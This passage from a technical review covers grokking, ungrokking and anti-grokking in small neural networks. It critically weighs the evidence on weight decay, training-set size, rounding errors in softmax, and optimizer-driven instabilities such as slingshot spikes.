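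They also found that networks starting from a grokked solution ended with lower training loss than networks starting from random weights on the same small dataset, so the new networks had reached a worse solution. This suggests that grokking can last, since a grokked network can keep much of its accuracy when trained on a small dataset from which a new network would have difficulty learning the rule.

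It also means that failing to grok from scratch is weak evidence that a dataset is below the critical size, because a network that needs more time than the experiment allows looks the same as one that will never generalize. *Omnigrok* (2022) had earlier reported a critical training-set size for algorithmic tasks and found that on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, the time to generalize also rises rapidly near such a size.

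Singh and colleagues put the critical size at about 25% of all pairs and describe grokking below it as impossible, but their longest runs lasted 30,000 epochs. Varma and colleagues trained a network on 1,532 examples, only 12% of all pairs, and it generalized fully after 18 million epochs, 600 times as long as those runs. The two setups differ in other ways too, but a threshold from short runs probably reflects training time more than efficiency. Ungrokking avoids this problem because the network has already found the generalizing circuit and then loses it.

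### Whether weight decay is the cause

In the two-circuit model, only weight decay distinguishes between the circuits, so the theory does not cover the anti-grokking that Prakash and Martin found without weight decay.

Singh and colleagues claim to have refuted the idea that generalizing depends on smaller weights. They used knowledge distillation, in which a new network (the student) learns partly from the output probabilities of a trained one (the teacher). The teacher had grokked addition modulo 113, and the student was trained on addition modulo 107. With only 20% of the pairs, the student failed to generalize on its own. When it also learned from the teacher, it generalized quickly, even without weight decay and while its weights kept growing.

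This shows that a network can generalize late without shrinking its weights, but it is weaker evidence against the efficiency argument, which concerns networks that learn from the correct answers alone. The teacher's probabilities carry extra information about the rule, so the student effectively has more than 20% of the data. Growing weights are also compatible with an efficient circuit. A circuit is more efficient if it produces larger scores with weights of the same size, and without weight decay both the scores and the weights can keep growing.

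Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, raise a more serious difficulty: small weights might cause generalization, or a network might be able to shrink its weights only after it generalizes. They also describe another way weight decay could matter. With an optimizer such as Adam, the relative change in the weights at each step is roughly the learning rate divided by the size of the weights, which they call the effective learning rate. Halving the weights doubles this rate, which makes it easier for the network to replace its old features.

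To separate the two effects, they rescaled the weights to a constant size after each step and changed the learning rate directly. Using the same architecture as Varma and colleagues on addition modulo 117, they could trigger grokking at any point in training by raising the learning rate. So grokking doesn't require the weights to shrink, and weight decay may work partly by speeding up the search. Efficiency could still determine where the search ends, because the more efficient circuit still gives higher scores when the size of the weights is fixed.

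The effective learning rate alone also does not obviously explain why ungrokking has a threshold in dataset size, or why that threshold stays the same when weight decay changes. Repeating the ungrokking experiment while holding the size of the weights constant would directly test whether weight decay's pull towards zero destroys the generalizing circuit.

*Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) proposes instead that weight decay makes the network's solution more uniform, so that correct answers spread from training examples to neighbouring inputs. A specially designed training set can then limit the test accuracy that grokking reaches. If this is right, two subsets of the same size could differ in how well they preserve a grokked solution. Varma and colleagues varied the size of the subset but did not design its structure.

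### Label noise and the idea of two separate circuits

The sharp threshold also depends on the assumption that circuits fall into two separate clusters, one that generalizes efficiently and one that memorizes inefficiently. Varma and colleagues expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies. Shrinking the training set might then degrade the network gradually, skill by skill.

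Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, found something close to two clusters on a different task, sparse parity, where the answer depends on only a few of the input bits. Before grokking, a dense subnetwork that generalized poorly dominated the outputs. The weights of a small group of neurons then grew rapidly while those of the others slowly shrank, and after grokking a sparse subnetwork dominated instead.

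The division is less clear in modular addition. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on half of the pairs modulo 113, with a share of the training answers replaced by random wrong ones. Fitting the wrong answers requires memorizing, since no rule produces them. Large networks fitted all the wrong answers, and their test accuracy was poor when there were many.

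These networks still contained the rule. Liu and Lu broke down each neuron's weights into frequencies and kept only the strongest one. With 80% of the training answers wrong, this filtering raised test accuracy to nearly 100%, so the network had learned the rule from only about 1,280 correct answers out of roughly 6,380. The removed components mostly held the memorized wrong answers.

Liu and Lu also tried keeping whole neurons instead of frequencies, ranking them by how much they seemed to contribute to the rule and removing the low-ranked ones. Test accuracy improved far less than with filtering. The same neurons are evidently used for both generalizing and memorizing. The two circuits can therefore be distinct computations without occupying separate parts of the network, and weight decay acts on weights that they share. The two-circuit model calculates a separate weight penalty for each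 circuit and adds them up, which is only an approximation.

These networks trained on wrong answers from the start, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when wrong answers are introduced after a network has grokked. It shows that a network can have low test accuracy even when its general rule is nearly intact. The same could be true of mildly ungrokked networks. It is less likely for networks trained on the smallest subsets, where the trigonometric part had become extremely weak relative to the memorizing part.

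### New facts, unlearning and edited text

A grokked network may also have to learn new information. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, using questions that combine two stored facts, such as where a person's wife was born. They trained the transformers on 40,000 artificial facts until the models could combine facts that had never appeared together in a training question. They then continued training on 2,000 new facts, along with 8,000 of the old ones and questions that combined old facts.

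The networks could often use a new fact immediately if it came first in the chain, but if it came second, they found the right intermediate person and failed to give the final answer. Fixing this failure took either another grokking phase or much more data. The grokked circuit still worked for old facts, so the failure is a limit on what the networks had learned, not a loss of generalization. Networks that had seen each fact in both positions from the start learned without a long grokking phase and handled new facts equally well.

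Machine unlearning is a harsher test because it deliberately disrupts part of what a network has learned. In *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners*, Liang and Li (2025) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They applied the same unlearning methods to copies saved before and after grokking, to make them forget some of the images in two classes without harming performance on the rest.

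One method, SCRUB, trains a network to keep its old outputs on some data and move away from them on the data it should forget. When the target was 15% of the images in the two classes, a grokked ResNet's (a common type of image network) test accuracy rose from 80.7% to 81.9%, while its accuracy on the images to forget fell from 100% to 79.5%. The copy from before grokking also kept its test accuracy of about 73%, but it hardly forgot anything.

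A smaller convolutional network fared much worse. The same method cut the grokked copy's test accuracy from 64.9% to 27.9% and the earlier copy's from 51.7% to 23.2%. The grokked copy still scored higher, but it lost 37 percentage points, compared with 29 for the earlier copy. Grokking can make a network easier to edit, but these results do not show that it reliably protects generalization. In their language-model experiments, Liang and Li count an example as "locally grokked" if the network had already learned it well early in training, so those results are not really about grokking.

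A model can also lose a rule when the evidence for it changes but the amount of data does not shrink. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained small language models and tested whether they continued "Sue cried because" with "she". In one run on web text, accuracy on such tests reached 94% by step 925 and fell to near zero by step 3,500, even though the data had not changed. The model had switched to the more common pronoun "he", though it still answered correctly when the name was male. Li and Sreedhar call this "natural ungrokking", but it involves neither a smaller dataset nor the long delay of grokking.

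In a collection of simple stories where "she" follows girls' names often enough, the rule survived in all nine runs. When Li and Sreedhar changed every such "she" to "he", the rule failed in all three runs, but it survived in every run when they changed only 44% of them, which left about equal evidence for and against the rule. For a second rule, the choice between "a" and "an", average accuracy fell steadily from 96% to zero as they reversed more of the evidence.

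Adding evidence to the web text did not preserve the pronoun rule, even when supporting examples of the added kind outnumbered contrary ones by more than 3,000 to 1. Li and Sreedhar conclude that rules are easier to destroy than to restore. But their added sentences used different names from the test, so the model also had to generalize across names. Most of the added evidence also arrived before the rule collapsed, so the experiment mainly tested prevention rather than restoration. For modular addition, the efficiency argument predicts that an ungrokked network would eventually generalize again if the missing pairs returned, though this could take millions of epochs near the critical size.

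## Very long training on unchanged data

Unlike ungrokking, anti-grokking requires only more training steps on the same data. Almost all the evidence for it comes from three experiments by Prakash and Martin, who trained networks in existing grokking setups for much longer than earlier researchers had.

### Handwritten digits

*Grokking and Generalization Collapse* describes the first and best documented of these experiments. The network had to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST. It had 784 inputs (one per pixel), two hidden layers of 200 neurons, and ten outputs, one per digit. Prakash and Martin trained it on only 1,000 images, 100 of each digit, and tested it on 10,000 others. They also multiplied the usual starting weights by 8. Small training sets and large starting weights both delay generalization, and *Omnigrok* had combined them to produce grokking on digits.

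The target output for each image was 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine, and the error was the squared distance from that target. Training used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0005, no weight decay and 200 images per step. The 10 million steps, or 2 million passes through the training images, took about 11 hours on one graphics card.

Training accuracy levelled off near 100% between 10,000 and 100,000 steps. Test accuracy began to climb quickly at around 100,000 steps and peaked near 1 million. Over the next 9 million steps it fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect and the weights kept growing.

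Squared error makes this fall harder to explain. Unlike cross-entropy, which larger outputs can always reduce a little further, squared error reaches zero as soon as every output equals its target. This network had about 199,000 parameters and only 10,000 target values to match (ten per image), so it could probably match them all exactly in many different ways. Without weight decay, gradient descent with infinitely small steps would stop at the first exact match it reached.

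Rounding errors in the usual 32-bit calculation of cross-entropy can ruin a trained network, but Prakash and Martin also ran the digit experiment in 64-bit arithmetic, so these errors can't be the cause here.

In a repeat of the experiment with starting weights multiplied by 4 instead of 8, everything happened earlier. Test accuracy averaged 0.89 between 50,000 and 500,000 steps and 0.62 after that. The overall size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) averaged 16.8 in the high-accuracy period and 27.6 afterwards. The May 2026 paper describes these numbers as coming from a test on rescaled copies of saved networks, but the earlier turning points fit a separate training run better. Even after the fall, the network was better at new digits than in the first 50,000 steps, when test accuracy averaged 0.49 and the network got only 73% of its training images right.

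### Two transformers

The second experiment used a one-layer transformer with the same dimensions as Nanda and colleagues' network, also trained on addition modulo 113. Test accuracy averaged 0.97 after grokking and 0.68 at the late checkpoints, with a standard deviation of 0.11. To examine the weights more closely, Prakash and Martin picked three saved networks, one from each stage, with test accuracies of 0.13, 1.0 and 0.60.

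The third experiment, added in May 2026, used an eight-layer model in the style of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Like He and colleagues' networks, it had to answer two-step questions, which combine two stored facts. The training data included 20 facts about each of 2,000 artificial entities, 40,000 facts in all, and roughly 480,000 two-step questions about them. The test used other two-step questions built from the same facts, so the model had been trained on both facts in each question but never on the two combined.

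This model also memorized first, generalized later and then got worse at the test questions, while training accuracy stayed mostly perfect. Prakash and Martin plot the decline and call it substantial, but they don't give a figure. The timing is also unclear, because they list a training length of 1.5 million steps but describe the network saved at that step as the first from the anti-grokking period. If both are right, the run ended just as the decline began. The run was also short compared with the digit experiment, with only about 1,500 passes through the data.

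| | Digits | Modular addition | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Three layers of weights | One-layer transformer | Eight-layer transformer |
| Optimizer | AdamW | Not listed | AdamW |
| Learning rate | 0.0005 | Not listed | 0.0001 |
| Weight decay | 0 | Not listed | 0.001 |
| Arithmetic | 64-bit | Not listed | Mixed precision |
| Test accuracy after the fall | About 0.5 | 0.68 on average | Plotted, no figure given |

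Prakash and Martin list the size of every part of the modular addition transformer but not its training settings, which matter because weight decay has a large effect on whether generalization lasts. They say the code accompanying the May 2026 paper contains the exact settings.

### The size of the fall

Prakash and Martin write in the abstract of their February 2026 paper that test accuracy "collapses back to chance" in both of the experiments they had done by then. Their measurements show a much smaller loss. In the experiment on classifying ten digits, chance accuracy is 0.1, and the network ended at about 0.5. In the experiment on addition modulo 113, chance accuracy is 0.009, and the network ended at 0.68. By May 2026 they had dropped the phrase, and the new abstract mentions only "decreasing test accuracy".

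The standard deviation of 0.11 for modular addition measures the spread among networks saved at different times, not among independent runs. A steady decline from about 0.85 to 0.5 could produce roughly this average and spread, but so could repeated dips and recoveries, which would be a different phenomenon.

The number of runs is also unclear. The settings for the digit experiment list a single random seed, 0, but one graph comes from a "replicate run", and a note on the weight measurements mentions various seeds. In May 2026, Prakash and Martin added that the three stages appeared in the same order across the seeds they had analysed, and that the start of the decline varied modestly. They don't give the number of seeds or the accuracy for each, so the typical size of the fall is unknown.

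### Templates in the digit network

Prakash and Martin propose a mechanism for the digit network. Each neuron in the first layer has one weight per pixel, so its weights can be displayed as an image, and the neuron responds strongly to inputs that resemble it. A standard matrix calculation gives the input pattern that the whole layer responds to most strongly.

Before grokking, this pattern looked like noise. At peak test accuracy it was a smooth ring, and after that accuracy fell it resembled a handwritten 8. The weights of some individual neurons had also come to look like digits. Prakash and Martin conclude that the network had started to store particular training examples, or prototypes, and to compare new images with them.

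A few weights had also become extremely large. In the first layer, they reached about −14.8 and +5.7, far outside the range at earlier stages. With the stated settings, this layer's starting weights would all lie between −0.29 and +0.29. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, a single bright pixel can now shift a neuron's input by 14.8, whereas a whole image would typically have shifted it by 1 or 2 at the start. A stray mark at that pixel could then affect the neuron more than the rest of the digit does. This weakness would not show up on the training images if the network had adjusted to the few in which that pixel is bright.

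In May 2026, Prakash and Martin added tests with meaningless images. When they shuffled the pixels of each test image, the network from late in training classified most of the results as one of a few digits, especially 5. It also classified nearly all images of random noise as 5, with almost the same confidence each time. They conclude that its answers had come to depend more on an image's overall brightness than on its shape.

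These observations fit template memorization but don't establish it. A network has to give some answer to random noise, and at its peak it might also have chosen a single digit almost every time, but the published noise tests cover only the late network. The templates were also identified only by eye. A shape like an 8 could be a copy of one training image or an average of many, and an average would be a fairly general feature. Comparing the templates with all 1,000 training images and with the average image of each digit would help settle this.

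There is better evidence that something in these weights influences the network's answers. Replacing one suspicious direction in the first layer with a random one reduced the bias towards 5. A later section covers the analysis of weight spectra that identified this direction.

### Whether the transformer forgot its rule

For modular addition, Prakash and Martin describe the fall as catastrophic forgetting, mainly because the weight spectra changed differently than in the digit network. But their frequency measurements suggest that much of the rule survived.

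Like Nanda and colleagues' network, this transformer represented numbers as waves, here with frequencies 6, 16 and 49. Its first set of weights, the embedding, turns each number into a list of 128 values. At peak accuracy, these three frequencies made up 89% of the embedding's strength (measured by squared size). In the late network they made up 12%, although they were still the three strongest. An even spread over all frequencies would have given them about 5%.

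Prakash and Martin averaged the output scores of answers by their distance from the correct one. In the late network, the correct answer still had the highest average score, and the same three frequencies still dominated the pattern. The strongest frequency had 48 times as much power as at the peak, so its waves were about seven times as high. The rule therefore seems to have produced larger scores than before, while other parts of the network grew enough to outweigh it for some pairs, much as memorized wrong answers did in Liu and Lu's networks.

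Averages like these can be misleading. Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026) prove in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* that averaging over all pairs with the same answer can make even a pure lookup table appear to have learned addition. The average includes training pairs, for which the table already holds the right answers.

The late network's 60% test accuracy is a separate reason to think that the rule partly survived. A lookup table gets almost no unseen pairs right. If it also treated a + b and b + a as the same question, it could answer the unseen pairs whose mirror image was in the training data. That would be about 30% of them if Prakash and Martin trained on 30% of all pairs, as Nanda and colleagues did. Liu and Lu's filtering method would test whether the rule survived more directly, by keeping only the three frequencies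 in the late network's weights and measuring its accuracy on unseen pairs. If accuracy returned to nearly 100%, the network would not have forgotten the rule.

The cause of the interference depends on the missing settings. The huge growth in the scores suggests weak weight decay or none, but Nanda and colleagues found no grokking on this task without regularization. If Prakash and Martin used cross-entropy in 32-bit arithmetic without weight decay, rounding errors could well have caused the interference. In one such run in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026), test accuracy dropped from 61% to 23%, while a version with the calculation corrected reached 85%.

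### The effect of weight decay

Prakash and Martin repeated the digit experiment with a weight decay of 0.01 and no other changes. Test accuracy fell slightly after its peak and then stayed near it for a long time, and the weights stopped growing.

At this learning rate, a weight decay of 0.01 shrinks a weight by five millionths of its value each step. That is negligible over a few thousand steps, but if the training data don't counteract the decay, the weight halves in about 139,000 steps, and the run is long enough for 72 such halvings. Even very weak weight decay can therefore remove whatever accumulates slowly over millions of steps.

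The same calculation applies to the experiment on two-step questions, where weight decay was not zero. That run had a smaller learning rate, weaker decay and fewer steps, so decay alone would have shrunk an unused weight by only 14% over the entire run. Because weight decay was so weak in practice, the decline in that experiment is not evidence that anti-grokking occurs under strong regularization.

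The control used the same data and network as the main digit run, which also makes it less likely that the fall in that run came from either one alone. But the control doesn't show what accumulates without weight decay.

Weight growth is not enough to explain the fall. Singh and colleagues' student network generalized while its weights grew, and Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau found many more such cases in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025). They also report that extra layers make it possible to "grok or ungrok" without explicit regularization. A deeper network's implicit bias could therefore be part of the explanation, but they did not analyse the digit run.

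### Overfitting or a restless optimizer

The obvious explanation is ordinary overfitting, in which a network learns accidental details of its training examples and does worse on new ones. In May 2026, Prakash and Martin themselves described the late stage as "a classical overfitting phase". A training set of 1,000 images is small for this network, and weight decay, a standard remedy for overfitting, nearly prevented the fall.

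Training accuracy of 100% doesn't rule this out. The network classifies an image correctly as soon as the right output is the largest of the ten, for example 0.6 when the next largest is 0.3. The squared error can keep falling long after that, as training moves each output closer to 1 or 0. If most of this further fitting happened after step 1 million, the digit run would be a slow case of ordinary overfitting.

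If the error was already close to zero by then, there was almost nothing left to fit, and something else must have moved the weights. AdamW is a plausible candidate. Ignoring weight decay, its step for each weight is

step = learning rate × (average recent gradient) / (√(average recent squared gradient) + ε)

where ε was 10⁻⁸. A steady gradient g cancels out of this fraction almost completely as long as it is much larger than ε:

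| Size of a steady gradient | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000495 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.00025 |
| 0.0000000001 | 0.000005 |

A gradient a million times smaller therefore produces nearly the same step. Gradients that keep changing sign produce smaller steps because they partly cancel in the numerator's average, but those steps still don't shrink in proportion to the gradients. If every step were full size and in the same direction, a first-layer weight would reach −14.8 in only about 29,000 steps, or 0.3% of the run.

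The optimizer may also have failed to converge. With these settings, Thilak and colleagues' condition for a simplified version of Adam guarantees convergence only if the curvature of the error is below 0.00004. If the squared error is averaged over the ten outputs, as is usual, the curvature with respect to a single output's bias (a constant added to that output) is already 0.2, or 5,000 times the limit. Near an exact fit, the effective step size grows until the network overshoots. The error then rises slightly, the steps shrink, and the cycle can repeat.

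*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier work on this effect, which usually concerns squared error because the curvature does not vanish there as the network fits its data. The paper traces the sudden error spikes seen with cross-entropy to rounding and shows that 64-bit arithmetic removes them. The digit run used 64-bit arithmetic and squared error, so it avoided the rounding problem but not the growth in effective step size.

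Small overshoots don't necessarily affect training accuracy, since an output can move from 1 to 0.8 and still be the largest. Over millions of steps, however, they could move the network from one exact fit to another. Nothing in the training data would favour the fits that generalize, and without weight decay nothing would favour small weights. This would explain the long delay, the growing weights, the perfect training accuracy and the effect of weight decay. But this explanation is an inference from the settings, and no published experiment tests it. It also doesn't explain why the weights came to look like digits, which overfitting explains more naturally.

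A few experiments could distinguish between the two explanations. A graph of the training error would show whether the network still had anything to fit after step 1 million. Researchers could also restart training from the network saved at its peak, with a much smaller learning rate, a larger ε or plain gradient descent. If test accuracy then stayed high while the training error kept falling, the optimizer would be the likely cause.

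### Replications and counterexamples

No independent group appears to have repeated the digit experiment. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* discusses anti-grokking, but its runs last at most 50,000 steps. It predicts that the collapse should show hysteresis, meaning that a network would not return along the same path when the conditions are reversed. Nobody has tested this yet. Other studies are designed in ways that keep them from observing late losses. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, training stops as soon as test accuracy has exceeded 98% in three consecutive evaluations.

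Janati and colleagues come closest to an independent replication. They trained transformers on modular addition, using Muon, a newer optimizer, for most of the weights. Test accuracy fell below 95% at some point after grokking with all nine combinations of settings they tried. In six of the nine, training accuracy also fell below 95% at the same time at least once. They distinguish such joint failures from anti-grokking, in which training accuracy stays perfect. The other three are closer to what Prakash and Martin describe, because no recorded evaluation had both accuracies below 95%, but a brief dip in test accuracy would produce the same record.

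Generalization has also lasted in some fairly long runs. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 97 with momentum-based gradient descent and weight decay. Test accuracy passed 99% at step 33,000 and was 99.35% at step 400,000, still improving slowly. Training therefore continued after the network generalized for 11 times as long as it had taken to generalize. In the digit experiment, test accuracy had fallen to about half once the run was ten times as long as the time to peak accuracy. The addition result comes from one seed, and the two experiments differed in task, optimizer, error measure and weight decay.

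Janati and colleagues report two more sets of stable runs. In the first, they corrected the rounding errors in cross-entropy from step 6,000 on. Measured test accuracy never fell below 98.86% in any of the five seeds, and all five were at 100% at step 100,000. In the second, they froze the first and last sets of weights (the embeddings and the output layer) soon after the network had generalized and kept training the rest of the network. Test accuracy was at least 95% in all 4,519 evaluations, which covered five runs with a combined 451,400 steps after grokking.

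These runs show that a generalizing solution can last through a few hundred thousand steps of continued training. They are weak evidence about longer periods, since the digit network was still improving at that stage. All of them used weight decay, as did the only 10-million-step run in which test accuracy stayed near its peak. It would be a much stronger counterexample if generalization lasted through a long run without weight decay, particularly with an optimizer other than Adam. At 11 hours each, ten digit runs with AdamW and ten with plain gradient descent would take about nine days on the graphics card that Prakash and Martin used.

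## Repeated loss and recovery of test accuracy

Test accuracy sometimes drops after grokking and soon recovers. Janati and colleagues recorded drops below 95% with every combination of settings they tried, and many networks in other studies dipped and recovered without intervention. These networks may have switched to a memorizing solution and back, in which case neither solution was stable. Or a bad training step may have moved them away from a generalizing solution and they soon returned to it, which could happen if that solution were a stable attractor.

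Training accuracy helps distinguish a switch to a memorizing solution from a temporary breakdown, in which the network computes neither solution properly. A memorizing solution fits the training data, so during a switch training accuracy should stay near 100% while test accuracy falls. If both fall together, the network has broken down, as happened in most of Janati and colleagues' settings.

A network that regains its test accuracy within a few hundred steps probably still had most of the rule, since learning it from scratch can take much longer. The trigonometric solution in Nanda and colleagues' network took about 8,000 epochs to develop.

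### The slingshot cycle

The best-known spikes occur in the slingshot cycle. Thilak and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 with Adam and no weight decay. It fitted the training data by about step 300, and from then on the weights of its last layer grew in cycles. In each cycle, the weights grew rapidly while the training loss (the average error) stayed very low. Then the loss spiked, the network got some training examples wrong, and the growth stopped. The loss fluctuated wildly until the weights started growing again.

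The features, which are the inputs to the last layer, hardly changed while that layer's weights grew. When the loss spiked, the features changed quickly and test accuracy usually jumped. Liu and colleagues also trained networks on modular division, where test accuracy rose abruptly with each spike and reached 100% after 500,000 training steps.

The network kept its gains in test accuracy through the quiet periods. These steps therefore don't look like alternation between a generalizing solution and a non-generalizing one, which would make test accuracy fall at every second spike. Once test accuracy is 100%, another spike can only lower it, so it matters whether the network then recovers. Thilak and colleagues plot many such curves but give no figures for how deep the dips are or how long recovery takes.

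They saw slingshots and generalization on all 18 arithmetic datasets in their appendix. Slingshots also appeared in image classifiers, and with the optimizers Adam, AdamW and RMSProp, but not with gradient descent. When they trained vision transformers on 10,000 to 50,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, test accuracy was usually highest after the slingshots had begun, but with some settings it was highest before the first one.

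### How rounding errors cause spikes

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, describe a rounding error that they call softmax collapse. Calculating cross-entropy involves adding up the exponentials of all the scores. Divided by the right answer's exponential, this sum is 1 plus a small amount for each wrong answer. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, adding anything smaller than about 0.00000012 to 1 leaves exactly 1. This happens once the right answer's score leads all the others by about 16, because e^(−16) is about 0.0000001. The loss on that example is then exactly zero, and so is the gradient that would raise the right answer's score. In 64-bit arithmetic, the lead has to be about 36.

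On its own, softmax collapse stops a network from improving but doesn't make it worse. Prieto and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. With enough training data, test accuracy began to rise, then stopped rising when the collapse occurred, which was later in 64-bit arithmetic. When they trained on only 40% of the pairs, the collapse occurred before test accuracy had risen at all. When they replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly, the network generalized from the same 40%, still without weight decay.

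Prieto and colleagues suspected that softmax collapse might also trigger slingshots, and Liu and colleagues worked out how it could. In exact arithmetic, the gradients for all the scores of an example add up to zero, because the gradient that raises the right answer's score balances those that lower the wrong answers' scores. Softmax collapse rounds the right answer's gradient to zero and leaves the others. With three possible answers, the gradients might be −2, +1 and +1 (in units of 10⁻⁸) before rounding and 0, +1 and +1 after it.

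This imbalance makes the average of the last layer's weights drift opposite to the average of the features, and the features then drift opposite to those weights. Each drift strengthens the other, so both grow exponentially. The drift is fastest for the examples the network is least sure of, and it can eventually reduce their lead. When an example's lead falls below 16 again, its missing gradient suddenly returns.

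By then Adam has adjusted to extremely small gradients, so the returning one produces a very large step. Liu and colleagues estimate its size from an average gradient of 3 × 10⁻⁹ before the spike and a returning gradient of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Adam mixes the old and new values, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 for the gradient and 0.95 and 0.05 for its square:

average gradient = 0.9 × (3 × 10⁻⁹) + 0.1 × (1.2 × 10⁻⁷) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁸

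root of the average squared gradient ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁸

step = 0.001 × (1.5 × 10⁻⁸) / (2.7 × 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁸) ≈ 0.0004

The measured steps are consistent with this. In the last layer, they averaged around 0.00001 before a spike and clustered near +0.0004 and −0.0004 during it. Because so many weights moved that far at once, the network's predictions became almost random.

Liu and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the supposed causes of the spikes. The spikes disappeared when they trained in 64-bit arithmetic, and also when they used 64 bits only to calculate the loss. The spikes also disappeared when they kept 32-bit arithmetic but subtracted the average from each example's gradients, so that the gradients added up to zero again. This last test is the most specific, because it corrects the imbalance without increasing the precision of the arithmetic.

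Another experiment tested the recovery by switching from Adam to plain gradient descent once the training loss had reached exactly zero. The learning rate was set to 100,000 to imitate the largest steps that Adam can take. The spike came at about the same time as with Adam, but the network never recovered. With Adam, the large gradients during the spike increase the denominator of the update, which makes the next steps smaller. Recovery from a spike therefore depends on the optimizer as well as the solution. Probably no solution could have lasted at a learning rate of 100,000, so the failure to recover is not evidence that this one was fragile.

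Thilak and colleagues suspected that high curvature of the loss causes slingshots, and they measured a brief peak in curvature near each one. Liu and colleagues prove that with cross-entropy, the curvature approaches zero as the network fits its training data more closely, so high curvature is unlikely to be the trigger. The two results are compatible if the curvature rises only when the loss does.

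### Instability that remains with weight decay

Liu and colleagues trained all these networks without weight decay. They argue that weight decay would prevent this kind of spike, because it limits the size of the weights and so the lead of the right answer. But Thilak and colleagues found that strong weight decay doesn't make training stable. They trained transformers on modular division, addition and multiplication with strengths from 0 to 1. As weight decay increased, the slingshot cycles disappeared and the networks reached high test accuracy quickly, with no long delay. The loss and accuracy curves remained unstable, however, and Thilak and colleagues conclude that weight decay "does not decrease training instability". (In their main text they describe well-tuned weight decay as stable, which is hard to square with these curves.)

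This instability could come from the size of the optimizer's steps. Itin (2026), in *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability*, gives the relevant limit. With a momentum of β, training near a minimum becomes unstable when the learning rate times the curvature exceeds

2 × (1 + β) / (1 − β)

Training is stable along a direction only while the learning rate times the curvature stays below a limit, which is 2 without momentum and 38 for Adam with the usual β of 0.9. For Adam, the curvature is measured after Adam rescales each weight's gradient. In many runs that use the whole training set at every step, the curvature rises until the product reaches this limit, and then stays there. The network then bounces back and forth along the direction of highest curvature while the loss keeps falling on average. Researchers call this the edge of stability.

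Oscillations of this kind don't depend on rounding. Liu and colleagues trained a network 20 units wide that had oscillations early in training and spikes late. Using 64-bit arithmetic removed the spikes but not the oscillations. They also found new spikes, unrelated to precision, when they set the target probability of the right answer slightly below 1. The loss then can't approach zero, so the curvature doesn't vanish. Weight decay also keeps the loss away from zero and probably has the same effect, though their experiments did not test this.

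Janati and colleagues used weight decay, but test accuracy stayed high in the runs in which they corrected the rounding errors. So weight decay doesn't always rule out rounding as a cause of dips, at least with the Muon optimizer. Repeating Thilak and colleagues' runs with strong weight decay in 64-bit arithmetic would show how much of the instability in those runs comes from rounding.

### Oscillations before grokking

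In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) studied oscillations in networks with weight decay. In one run on addition modulo 97, training accuracy was close to perfect within 300 steps and test accuracy reached that level at around step 7,000, with both oscillating along the way. They then varied the learning rate and weight decay and measured how strongly the training loss oscillated during the first 400 steps. The settings with strong early oscillations were largely the ones with high test accuracy at step 10,000. A high learning rate also increased oscillations, but these oscillations did not necessarily lead to grokking.

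They offer several possible explanations. The network could be escaping from one local solution after another, or it could be moving along a narrow valley with steep sides. In a valley, it bounces between the sides while moving slowly along the floor, so its loss oscillates even though it never changes to a different solution.

The measurements by Notsawo and colleagues fit a valley better than a series of separate solutions, but they are not conclusive. The curvature was large in the steepest direction and close to zero in the flattest, with almost no negative curvature except during slingshots. They also followed a straight line from a network's starting weights through its weights just after grokking, and found two points with minimal training loss, only one of which also had minimal test loss. Solutions with and without generalization can therefore lie on the same line in weight space,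 but this does not mean training moves between them.

### Whether spikes switch a network to generalizing

Thilak and colleagues found that without weight decay or other explicit regularization, grokking occurred almost only when slingshots began. Increasing Adam's constant ε to 10⁻⁵ eliminated both slingshots and grokking. This is weaker evidence of a link between them than it seems, because ε also limits the size of the steps. Prieto and colleagues found that a large ε alone can stop learning when gradients are extremely small.

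Itin tested the connection more directly by damping the spikes. If a spike switches a network from memorizing to generalizing, damping it should delay grokking. He used the same task and the same kind of transformer as Nanda and colleagues and trained for 50,000 steps. He compared ordinary AdamW with four variants: one that caps the size of the gradient (clipping), one that takes shorter steps when recent gradients have been large (VRAdam), and a related damping rule at two strengths. He ran each from three seeds with a weight decay of 1, and again with no weight decay.

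| Optimizer | Steps to grok, with weight decay | Largest loss, with weight decay | Largest loss, without weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 14,600 | 0.57 | 4.16 |
| Clipping | 18,400 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| VRAdam | 15,500 | 0.45 | 4.77 |
| Strong damping | 15,600 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Weak damping | 13,100 | 0.33 | 58 |

Each figure is the median of three runs. The largest loss is the highest training loss between 1,000 steps after memorization and the end of the run.

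All 15 runs with weight decay grokked, after 11,400 to 21,900 steps. Clipping and strong damping reduced the largest spike in a typical run about fourfold, but delayed grokking by no more than the differences between seeds. The first seed was the slowest with every optimizer, at 18,000 steps or more, so the starting weights and the choice of training pairs seem to have affected when the runs grokked more than the size of the spikes did.

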